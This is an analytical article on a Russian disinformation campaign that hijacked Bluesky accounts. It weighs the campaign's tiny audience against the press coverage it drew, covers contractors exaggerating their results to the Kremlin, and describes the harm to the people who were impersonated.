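*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes the effect on attitudes as the most fiercely argued question in the field. People often correct their view of a fact when they see new evidence, but they change their opinions slowly and for many reasons besides the media. Still, the report cites long-term studies that support an influence on attitudes. In one, the political scientists Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof used the boycott of The Sun in Merseyside to measure the tabloid's effect on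 Euroscepticism in England, and found that attitudes to the EU became more favourable where people stopped reading it. But that was the effect of a daily newspaper over many years, and hardly anyone can have seen the hijacked posts more than a few times.

If one view in 1,000 changed somebody's opinion, a generous assumption, the campaign would have persuaded about 100 people. Most of the posts were about France and Armenia, but many of the known owners of the hijacked accounts were Americans whose followers presumably can't vote in either country.

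Someone who sees Matryoshka's claims on X, in a Telegram channel and then on a professor's Bluesky account may still start to believe them because repetition makes them familiar. Nobody has tested whether this happened, and a test would require following the same people across several networks for months.

### The perception hack

Bodnar responded to the alarm about the hijackings by saying that "sophistication isn't impact". He told AFP that Matryoshka is "a perception hack" that has its effect mainly through what the public thinks of it, and much less by persuading people online. On this view, the video about French police matters less than the belief that Russia can post from anyone's account.

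This is compatible with Bodnar's earlier remark about one success in 100 videos. A video that reaches millions makes people think the operation is powerful, and they may then take the next hundred failures too seriously.

The news coverage of the hijackings fits his description well. Nobody has published how many people read it, but The New York Times, The Independent and the many outlets that carry AFP's reports almost certainly reached far more people than the posts did. The Times article came out six days before Bluesky's statement and gives no view count for the hijacked posts. The only audience figure in the version The Star carried is for the USAID video, which "millions of people" saw. A reader could easily think the Bluesky posts had reached a similarly large audience.

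People also attribute influence to Russia when nobody has claimed it. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, and users on X soon posted that Russian-run accounts supporting the AfD, Trump and the British party Reform UK had gone silent. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. A Czech member of the European Parliament shared one of the claims, and the newspaper Le Parisien repeated it.

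Graphika found that accounts in communities around the AfD published 40,365 posts on the Sunday after the strikes, 4% fewer than a week earlier and well within the normal range. The chart that people cited most often measured the web crawlers that collect pages for Yandex's search engine, not social media accounts. The mistaken claim about Russian bots got about 60 times as many views as the Bluesky campaign.

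DiResta also worries that such mistakes make it easier to dismiss people's real concerns. In 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Politicians then blamed all 200,000 for public opposition to data centres, although many Americans really do worry about their electricity bills. Exaggerating Matryoshka's reach similarly makes it easier to dismiss French voters who think their government spends too much on Ukraine, though they may have reached that opinion without Moscow's help.

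The perception hack argument, which holds that the operation works through publicity, is unproven. Researchers can count views, but nobody has measured whether articles about Matryoshka make readers more distrustful or more afraid of Russia. The articles may only have prompted readers to change their passwords. The claim that the operation works through persuasion is also unproven, and it looks less likely because the posts had a tiny audience.

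### What the operators tell the Kremlin

The leaked files show how contractors try to impress the Russian officials who pay for such work. According to dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), a German summary of The Insider's investigation, Ilya Gambashidze of the SDA wrote to the Presidential Administration that, in two years, Doppelgänger had become the only way to influence the Western public without the label "Russian propaganda". He also wrote that "the battlefield is the minds of the Earth's inhabitants" and that the firm's ideas were becoming part of how Western citizens saw the world. The Insider concluded that the team has had more failures than successes.

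The SDA also sent the Presidential Administration evidence of its work. According to Lyndell, the folder with the reposts about Zelensky's yacht also contained attempts to debunk the story. Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted the story, and JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast in December 2023 whether Americans should lose their Social Security benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. But the SDA may not have planted the story, and Vance had opposed aid to Ukraine long before he heard it.

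The SDA's files also say that the SDA created a meme mocking Zelensky, FinChannel reported. Musk shared the meme, and users reshared it 86,000 times. The number of reshares is easy to check on X, but the meme's origin is not, and a contractor has an obvious reason to take credit for any popular joke about Zelensky.

Storm-1516's reports to the Kremlin follow a similar pattern. gnidaproject found that the reports attributed millions of views to 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories, and that they emphasized debunks and how many people those reached. One report listed "successes in Armenia", where a fake story claimed that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan owned a mansion in Marseille. Storm-1516 is a different operation, but its reports went to the same official who supervised the SDA.

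Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, discussed an earlier SDA leak in his 2024 essay *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*. He argued that the firm was misleading its own government about its influence, and that alarmed Western coverage had helped it do so.

If Matryoshka's operators report their results in the same way, the articles in the Times and AFP were probably the best result of the Bluesky campaign. The operators could tell the Kremlin that they had made headlines around the world and leave out the 50 views. No leaked document shows that anyone made such a report about Bluesky.

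It is less obvious that people outside Russia should worry about this. If contractors deceive the Russian government into paying for useless videos, it has less money for sabotage or for operations that work. But the waste also harms other people, because an operation that keeps its funding will take over more accounts, clone more voices and send more emails to fact-checkers.

### Should journalists have covered the hijackings?

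In July 2025, ISD recommended reporting on Matryoshka only if a post gets notable organic engagement, the tactics change, or a large dataset reveals patterns that help people recognise the content. The hijacked posts did not get notable organic engagement, but they were worth reporting by ISD's standard because the tactics had changed. Matryoshka had not been known to use other people's accounts on Bluesky before.

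The news coverage also helped some of the victims. Gilbert deleted the video after a Times reporter contacted him, and other people may have checked their old accounts after reading about his. Bluesky published its advice on passwords six days after the article. It may have planned to anyway, but companies tend to explain security problems sooner when reporters are asking about them. These benefits don't depend on whether the videos persuaded anyone, because a hijacked account is a problem for its owner even if nobody watches what the intruder posts.

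DiResta insists that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", but still thinks platforms should disrupt failed operations before the accounts gain credibility. Publicity can help, since outsiders who recognise a video from one network can report copies on others. Even if careful reporters stayed silent, less careful people would still talk about Russian bots, as they did after the strikes on Yandex.

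However, the coverage could have helped the operators less. The Times followed CheckFirst's advice to explain the larger campaign behind the fakes, but it did not give the size of the audience. AFP reported the average of 50 views and Bodnar's comment, but only near the end of its article, after a headline and opening about hundreds of hijacked accounts.

Maristany de las Casas suggests that researchers can expose an operation by showing how weak it is. For the hijackings, that would mean a headline about how almost nobody watched what the stolen accounts posted. Such a story is accurate and gives the contractor little to boast about, but editors may not want to run it because it is less exciting.

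### The harm to people who were impersonated

Some of the campaign's harm did not depend on how many people saw the posts, and it may well have affected the owners of the hijacked accounts most. If the campaign used between 200 and 2,000 accounts and got 100,000 views, it hijacked one account for every 50 to 500 views.

For the owners of the hijacked accounts, it also matters who saw the posts. Fifty strangers will probably forget a video about French police, but an owner's followers may include colleagues, sources and former students. Pamela Wood, a political reporter, depends on readers trusting her to be impartial, and the intruders used her name to connect Ukraine with an attempt on the president's life. There are no public reports of any owner losing work or receiving threats because of the posts, but most of the owners have never spoken publicly.

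ISD warned in 2025 that academics whose voices the operators had cloned could face professional trouble or threats. Some of the clones praised terrorists or criticised vaccines. People whose accounts were hijacked have a better defence in one respect, because Bluesky can confirm that someone else used the account. But they have to explain a post under their own name, while someone whose cloned voice appears on a stranger's account can point out that the account isn't theirs.

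The fakes may also damage trust in the institutions they impersonate. Bodnar told Oremus and Jiménez that someone who has fallen for a video with an outlet's logo is "more likely to second-guess" that outlet's next one. Police forces may find it harder to warn the public if people have seen police logos on false warnings. Neither ISD nor CheckFirst measured whether trust in any of the impersonated institutions fell. A few hundred fakes that hardly anyone watched probably made no measurable difference to outlets as large as the BBC or DW. A little-known lecturer is more exposed, because the fake may be the first thing a stranger finds under the lecturer's name.

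The hijackings could also make people trust real accounts less. Until 2026, a Bluesky user could take an account's long history as good evidence that its owner had written the latest post. Now a reader who sees a surprising post from a professor has to consider that someone else may have written it, and a professor who regrets a post can blame a hijacker. With a few hundred known cases among 42 million accounts, readers should still assume at first that the owner wrote a surprising post.
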